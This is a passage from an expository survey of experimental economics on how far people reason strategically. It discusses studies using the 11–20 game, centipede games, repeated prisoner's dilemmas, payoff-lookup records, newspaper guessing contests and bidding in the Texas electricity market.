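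This limit restricts Ann's choice but doesn't determine it. Alaoui and Penta use a version of the 11–20 game paid in tokens. It keeps the bonus of 20 but also gives each player 10 tokens if both make the same request, so the best reply to 11 is 11. The table shows what Ann requests if she can take three steps from an anchor of 20.

| What Ann thinks of Bob | What she expects Bob to request | What Ann requests |
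|---|---|---|
| **He takes one step** | 19 | 18 |
| **He takes two steps** | 18 | 17 |
| **He takes two steps but thinks she takes none** | 19 | 18 |
| **He takes five steps** | 18, the furthest she can follow him | 17 |

Alaoui and Penta tested the model with 120 students in Barcelona. They divided the students into two groups, either by subject (mathematics and sciences or humanities) or by score on a test of strategic reasoning, and told them which group each opponent came from. According to a summary by Alaoui and colleagues, both groups made lower requests against science students and high scorers, whom they evidently expected to reason further. Both groups also made lower requests when the bonus rose from 20 to 80 tokens for both players.

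The third result concerns science students and high scorers facing a humanities student or low scorer. They made higher requests when that opponent had been playing against someone from the opponent's own group than when the opponent was playing against them. They seem to have realised that the opponent would try harder against a stronger player. The humanities students and low scorers did not react to whom their opponent was playing. The model predicts this too, because players who expect to be out-thought already reason to their own limit, whatever the opponent believes about them.

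All three results agree with the model, but its predictions are loose because it leaves the costs and values open and allows any request to stay the same. The k-rationalizable sets do not narrow these predictions, because they exclude no request at either bonus. Each request from 11 to 19 is a best reply to the request one higher, and 20 is a best reply for a player who assigns a probability of 90 per cent to 11 and 10 per cent to 13.

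### Teaching the game's logic

Alaoui and colleagues then spared 80 of these students the effort of reasoning by giving them a tutorial that explained the chain of best replies and how it leads infinitely sophisticated players to 11. The students played against people who had not seen the tutorial. A student who had requested 17 only because they expected an 18 should still request 17, since the opponents are the same. A lower request suggests that the student could not reason that far before the tutorial.

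| Students | Opponents, without the tutorial | Change in average request |
|---|---|---|
| **Science or high-scoring** | Same group | −0.71 |
| **Science or high-scoring** | Other group | −0.32 |
| **Humanities or low-scoring** | Same group | −0.85 |
| **Humanities or low-scoring** | Other group | −1.92 |

The tutorial made the most difference to students who considered their opponents stronger and the least to those who considered them weaker. The cost model implies this pattern because people need their full ability only when they expect the opponent to reason at least as far as they can.

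In a second experiment, 60 other students played without information about their opponents' group, and the tutorial did not change their requests significantly. Their beliefs about their opponents seem to have determined their choices, although they might have reached the limit of their reasoning ability against an opponent they thought was an expert.

The tutorial could have lowered requests in two ways besides teaching. It mentions 11 as the choice of perfectly rational players, which students could take as a recommendation. People who have just learned something also tend to overestimate how many others know it, so the tutorial might have changed what students expected of their opponents. But either effect should also have lowered requests in the second experiment. And few students can have taken 11 as an instruction, since only about half of those in the first experiment chose it even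 when both players had seen the tutorial.

### Raising one player's stakes

When the bonus rises for both players, Ann may think harder, or she may expect Bob to think harder. Raising only Ann's bonus does not fully separate these effects, because Bob might expect her to think harder, and she might respond to that. Alaoui and colleagues therefore let Ann play for the high bonus against a number that Bob had chosen when both players had the low bonus. Ann's beliefs about Bob should stay the same because his situation has not changed.

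Among the 60 students in the second experiment, requests fell when only their own bonus rose, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.054). Requests fell by a further 0.55 on average when the opponent's bonus rose too (p = 0.023). The students' own payoffs stayed the same in this second change, so the further drop must come from their beliefs, and people evidently consider how strong an incentive their opponent has to think.

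The first change is harder to interpret, because a higher bonus can lead a player to request less without reasoning any further. Suppose a player believes the opponent will request 17 with a probability of 45 per cent, 19 with 40 per cent and 11 with 15 per cent. With a bonus of 20, requesting 18 yields 26 tokens on average and requesting 16 yields 25. With a bonus of 80, requesting 18 yields 50 and requesting 16 yields 52. The player switches from 18 to 16 with the same beliefs, because the slightly higher chance of winning the larger bonus is worth more than the two tokens given up.

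An experimenter can avoid this problem by multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same number, which leaves the best replies unchanged for anyone who maximizes expected earnings. Teresa Esteban-Casanelles and Duarte Gonçalves scaled up incentives in games that elimination can solve, while holding the opponents' actions fixed. Higher stakes led people to make more sophisticated choices and fewer mistakes. This result is better evidence that effort responds to incentives.

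### Opponents who think further

Players in the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models always believe that others reason at lower levels than they do, so neither model allows for people who expect their opponent to out-think them. That expectation is natural when the opponent is a trained graduate student or a perfectly rational computer.

The belief that an opponent reasons further than oneself is awkward to model because the player who holds it cannot work out the reasoning she expects from her opponent. In the undercutting game with numbers up to 100 and an anchor of 50, for example, Ann might be able to follow the reasoning only as far as 48. She is sure Bob will go further but can't say how far, so she treats every number from 1 to 47 as equally likely. Naming 1 wins if Bob names 1 or 2, while any other number wins against at most one of his choices. Ann's best reply is therefore 1,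 and a researcher who relies on the anchor will put her at level 49 or above.

The studies above fill the gap with different assumptions. Agranov and colleagues suppose that students think the graduates are one level above them. A student who would guess 22 against classmates expects the graduates to reply to 22 with about 15, and so makes the level-4 guess of about 10. In Alaoui and Penta's model, a student whose limit is level 2 would still guess 22. The same person, with the same belief that the opponent is stronger, might appear to be at level 2 or level 4, depending on the assumption.

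Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, try to identify people whose beliefs fall outside the level-k family, including those who believe their opponent reasons further than they do. Their method is to look for choices that reveal such beliefs, and they test it in an experiment.

The ring games of Chen and colleagues give some idea of what people do when they expect to be out-thought. Players 2, 3 and 4 each had one action with the highest worst-case payoff, and it was never the solution action. When they faced the computers, 42 per cent of participants with a measured order of 2 chose this safe action every time as Players 3 and 4, compared with 24 per cent when they faced human choices. Knowing that an opponent is perfectly rational does not help someone who cannot work out what such an opponent will do. Playing safe is a sensible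 response, but it keeps the measured order low in a ring game, whereas Ann's guess in the undercutting game makes her look like an expert.

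## Stated beliefs, recorded attention and field data

In the undercutting game, naming 1 survives every round of elimination, but a player who names 1 while expecting a 3 is not rational. An experimenter cannot detect this mistake from the choice alone, but can ask what the player expects and check whether the choice is a best reply to that belief.

### Checking choices against stated beliefs

In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 two-player games with three actions per player and state how they expected their opponents to play. On average, participants failed to best-reply to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, compared with two thirds for someone choosing at random. Even after allowing for random errors, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that participants' choices and statements were based on the same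 beliefs.

*Online Appendix for Beliefs in Repeated Games*, by Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, collects the corresponding rates from other experiments. The first row for three actions comes from Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker.

| Actions per player | How participants played | Best replies to stated beliefs, per cent | Expected from random choice, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 60 rounds, with feedback | 75 to 79 | 50 |
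| **2** | 4 rounds, with feedback | 89 | 50 |
| **3** | 14 different games, no feedback | 54 | 33 |
| **3** | 12 different games, no feedback | 60 | 33 |
| **3** | 10 different games, no feedback | 67 | 33 |
| **3** | With feedback, rounds 1–10, then 11–20 | 60, then 73 | 33 |
| **4** | With feedback, rounds 1–10, then 11–20 | 49, then 63 | 25 |

These rates are well below the 93 per cent of Kneeland's participants who reached at least order 1. Her test of order 1 used a dominant action, which people rarely miss. They make many more mistakes when the best choice depends on what they expect others to do. People do better with practice and feedback, but most experiments on depth of reasoning offer neither. The upper bounds from ring games remain valid, but a measured order of 1 does not show that a person usually chooses the best action given their own beliefs.

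The ten games without feedback come from Rey-Biel (2009), *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*. In the games where one player's gain was the other's loss, 78 per cent of choices matched the equilibrium, which predicted play better than simple level-k models. This result is a reason not to treat one or two steps of reasoning as typical of every game.

### Beliefs that change between questions

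A player can act on their beliefs and still make a choice that doesn't match the belief they report. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, suggest that an uncertain person has a range of possible beliefs and draws a new one whenever they need it. In the two-by-two game, Row might give Right a probability of 0.10 when choosing and 0.25 when asked. Up is the best reply to the first belief and Down to the second, so the experimenter would record Row's correct choice of Up as a mistake.

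Wolff and Folli asked 55 people to choose one of four boxes. They won €7 if they avoided the box that a randomly selected participant in an earlier experiment had chosen, so the best reply was the box they had stated was least likely to be that participant's choice. People chose the best reply about 68 per cent of the time, and seeing more of the earlier choices made no difference on average. They were playing against past choices, so they did not have to consider how an opponent would respond to them.

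In a follow-up, Wolff and Folli asked for the same belief again after seven seconds, without giving any new information. People often gave a different answer. When people were more uncertain, their choices matched their stated beliefs less often.

However, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that stated beliefs reflected deeper strategic thinking than choices did. Random draws cannot explain this difference, because draws from the same range should favour neither. In an earlier version of their paper, they suggested that people paid more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing.

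According to Wolff (2023), level-k models also fail to describe the beliefs of about a quarter of people, who expect others to favour the middle options, including in the 11–20 game.

### Does asking for beliefs change them?

If asking people about their opponent prompts them to reason further, their later choices will look too sophisticated. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that asking for beliefs had mostly insignificant effects on later choices. Aoyagi and colleagues began asking for beliefs partway through a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In games with no fixed end, first-round cooperation was 11 percentage points higher after they started asking, but the difference was only 2 points and not significant after they accounted for the number of games people had already played.

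That second estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 7 points. The questions always came in the later games, so the estimate also assumes that practice had a steady effect. Other experiments have found that asking such questions does change play, so the objection still has some merit.

Experimenters can keep a question about beliefs from affecting a subject's first choice by asking it afterwards and without warning. The reported belief may still differ from the one behind the choice, because subjects may think seriously about their opponent only when asked, or make up a belief that justifies what they have just done.

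### Belief in rationality in the centipede game

Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, used stated beliefs to test both rationality and belief in rationality. In these games, player A moves first and third, and player B moves second.

| How the game ends | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops at once** | 20 | 10 |
| **B stops** | 10 | 40 |
| **A continues, then stops on the third move** | 40 | 30 |
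| **Both continue throughout** | 25 | 45 |

If A is rational, A stops on the third move. If B is certain of this, B stops on the second move, and if A expects that, A stops on the first. A should continue on the first move only if B is at least 1/3 likely to continue, and B should continue only if A is at least 2/3 likely to continue on the third move. Wang also designed a version with the same thresholds in which the two payoffs always add up to 50.

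Each version had 60 participants, who played 15 rounds. After choosing a plan, A players said whether they thought B had chosen to continue or stop. B players gave a probability for every combination of A's plan and A's answer. Wang could therefore check whether B was certain that A was rational, and whether B was also certain that A believed B was rational.

Players did not always meet these conditions in either version. A players more often chose in line with their stated beliefs in the constant-total version (p = 0.02), and they more often also believed that B was rational (p = 0.03). B players were also more often certain of A's rationality in that version, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). Wang attributes the pattern to players who care about the total payoff, which grows in the first version if they continue. For them, continuing can be rational even though it looks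 like a mistake judged by their own earnings.

Part of the difference may come from the question put to A players. An A who thinks B will continue with probability 0.4 should continue, because the expected payoff is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 22, compared with 20 from stopping. But the same A will truthfully answer that B is more likely to stop. Wang counts continuing after giving this answer as irrational, and such beliefs may be more common in one version than in the other.

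After A continued, B players rarely remained certain both that A was rational and that A believed B was rational. This is a problem for extensive-form rationalizability, which relies on such beliefs.

### Plans and beliefs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) studied 394 students who each played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another. If both students defected, each earned 25. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on their group. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other 12.

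Before each game, students chose one of ten plans, including Always Defect and Grim (cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for good). A game lasts four rounds on average, so when joint cooperation pays 32, two Grim players each expect 4 × 32 = 128. A player who switched to Always Defect would expect only 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. Against Always Defect, Always Defect yields 100 and Grim only 87. Both plans are equilibrium choices and therefore rationalizable, so choosing either one puts no upper bound on a student's order of rationality.

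Gill and Rosokha used the students' stated beliefs to assign levels. They classed students as level 1 if they thought the ten plans about equally likely, and as level 2 if they expected plans that do well against such a mix. In both cases the student's own plan also had to be close to a best reply to their stated belief, with a loss of at most 11 or 12 per cent. At that tolerance, the most students fitted exactly one level.

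| Classification | First game, per cent | Last game, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1 only** | 14.7 | 7.6 |
| **Level 2 only** | 20.1 | 32.7 |
| **Either level** | 34.5 | 25.6 |
| **Neither level** | 30.7 | 34.1 |

Some students chose the same plan but stated different beliefs. One student who chose Always Defect was certain that others would too, and counted as level 2. Another who chose it thought others were equally likely to always defect or to punish each defection twice, and fitted neither level.

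Gill and Rosokha did not include levels above 2, so their results cannot show that reasoning stops there. They found that students who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to be at level 2 than level 1, which fits the evidence from ring games that ability matters.

They interpret the increase in level 2 as a shift towards deeper reasoning, but experience is a simpler explanation. After 24 games against people who mostly defected, a student can expect defection without reasoning about the other players. Someone who is certain that others will always defect may have common belief in rationality, even though the method assigns them level 2.

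### Which payoffs people look at

A Row player who chooses Up without ever looking at Column's payoffs cannot have worked out that Column will choose Left.

In *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2001) hid the payoffs of 18 two-player games on a computer screen. Participants could look up their own and their partner's payoffs as often as they liked, but only one at a time, and the computer recorded the order of their lookups. Participants did not learn any results between games.

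Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared each participant with nine decision rules. In these games, level-1 players with a uniform anchor made the same choices as "optimists", who pick the action with the highest possible payoff. Level 1 better explained how participants searched for payoff information. It requires a player to look at all of their own payoffs, whereas optimism hardly restricts the search.

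Searches also helped to separate level 2 from one round of elimination followed by equal weights. In the two-by-two game, both rules lead Row to choose Up, and both use Column's four payoffs, but in a different order. A level-2 Row compares Column's average payoff from Left with the average from Right, so Row would naturally look up both payoffs from Left together. A Row who checks for dominance compares Column's payoffs from Left and Right when Row plays Up, and then again when Row plays Down.

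When Costa-Gomes and colleagues analysed only choices, the most common rules were level 2, the combined group of level-1 players and optimists, and one round of elimination. When they added data on participants' searches, levels 1 and 2 each accounted for nearly half of the participants. These two levels together account for 65 to 90 per cent of participants, and one round of elimination for at most 20 per cent, depending on how far one trusts their model of searching. Similarly, in the two-person guessing games, few people eliminated dominated guesses before responding to the rest.

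Records of which boxes participants open are better for ruling out reasoning than for proving it, because a participant may open every box and then guess. A participant who never opens the partner's boxes cannot have worked out the partner's best reply, but may have been capable of doing so. That participant also does not know the partner's payoffs, so the game lacks the complete information that k-rationalizability assumes. From the searches and choices in their guessing games, Costa-Gomes and Crawford concluded that most participants understood the rules and tried to earn as much as possible, but many had an oversimplified view of how others would choose.

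### Guessing contests in newspapers

In 1997, British and Spanish newspapers and a German science magazine invited readers to guess two thirds of the average guess. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) analyses the 7,900 entries.

| Publication | Entries | Average guess | Winning number | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***Financial Times*** | 1,476 | 18.9 | 13 | Two business-class return tickets to the United States |
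| ***Expansión*** | 3,696 | 25.5 | 17.0 | About $800 |
| ***Spektrum der Wissenschaft*** | 2,728 | 22.1 | 14.7 | About $600 |

The most popular guesses in all three contests were about 33, about 22, and the equilibrium of 0 or 1. The first two are the level-1 and level-2 guesses that were also common in the laboratory, so their popularity does not depend on having students as subjects or offering small prizes. The equilibrium was more popular in the contests than in the laboratory, where nobody in Nagel's sessions with a multiplier of 2/3 guessed 0 in the first round.

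Readers had one or two weeks to think and could consult other people, and those who enjoy such puzzles were probably more likely to enter. We cannot tell which of these differences led so many entrants to choose the equilibrium. Choosing it did not help them win, because the winning numbers were close to the level-3 guess of 14.8.

The organisers also had little control over what entrants knew or wanted. The *Financial Times* illustrated the rules with an example in which 20 won, which may have lowered the guesses. Some readers colluded, and a few entered *Expansión*'s contest more than once. To infer a level from an entry, we have to assume that the person acted alone, wanted the prize and started reasoning from 50. Even then, the entry is consistent with almost any order of rationality, because only the closest guess won.

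### Bidding in the Texas electricity market

In a market, researchers often do not know the payoffs either. Suppose a power company offers electricity at $40 per unit. It may have a cost of $30 and expect strong competition, or a cost of $20 and expect weak competition. Economists cannot tell which from the price alone, so they usually assume equilibrium bidding and infer the cost from the price. They cannot then use that inferred cost to test whether the firm bids as equilibrium predicts.

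Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, avoided this problem because they had separate data on firms' production costs. They studied an hourly auction in Texas that adjusted electricity supply to match demand. Each firm submitted a schedule of how much it would produce at different prices, and all firms received the same market-clearing price.

Hortaçsu and colleagues fitted a cognitive hierarchy model in which a firm's level could depend on its size and its managers' education. Larger firms had higher levels, and education had a smaller effect than size. Low-level firms asked such high prices that their plants often stood idle while plants that were more expensive to run operated. They estimate that raising these firms to the median level would make the market 9 to 16 per cent more efficient.

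A two-month outage at a nuclear plant reduced the supply of cheap power, so each firm could expect its own bids to affect the price more. Firms with high estimated levels adjusted to this change, while low-level firms did not. The model predicted profits during the outage better than one in which every firm best-replied to the others, even when Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated it without data from those months.

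This is good evidence that firms differ in how well they respond to competitors, but less direct evidence about what they believe. The researchers had to assume how a level-0 firm bids, how levels vary with size and education, and that firms wanted to maximize their profit from the auction. In discussing *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, the economist Ariel Pakes (2017) noted that the researchers had to make detailed assumptions nobody had tested, though he thought research on the question had to start somewhere. The levels also cannot serve as orders of rationality, because they come from a cognitive hierarchy model.

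Low levels may also reflect small stakes. *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, an earlier study of the same market, found that technical constraints and collusion could not explain the small firms' bids, and concluded that the scale of the payoffs mattered. A small firm earns less from better bidding, so it may have little reason to hire someone to work out what its competitors will do. The earlier study also found that small firms moved closer to the theoretical benchmark over time, while Hortaçsu and colleagues found no evidence of substantial learning in the market's early years.
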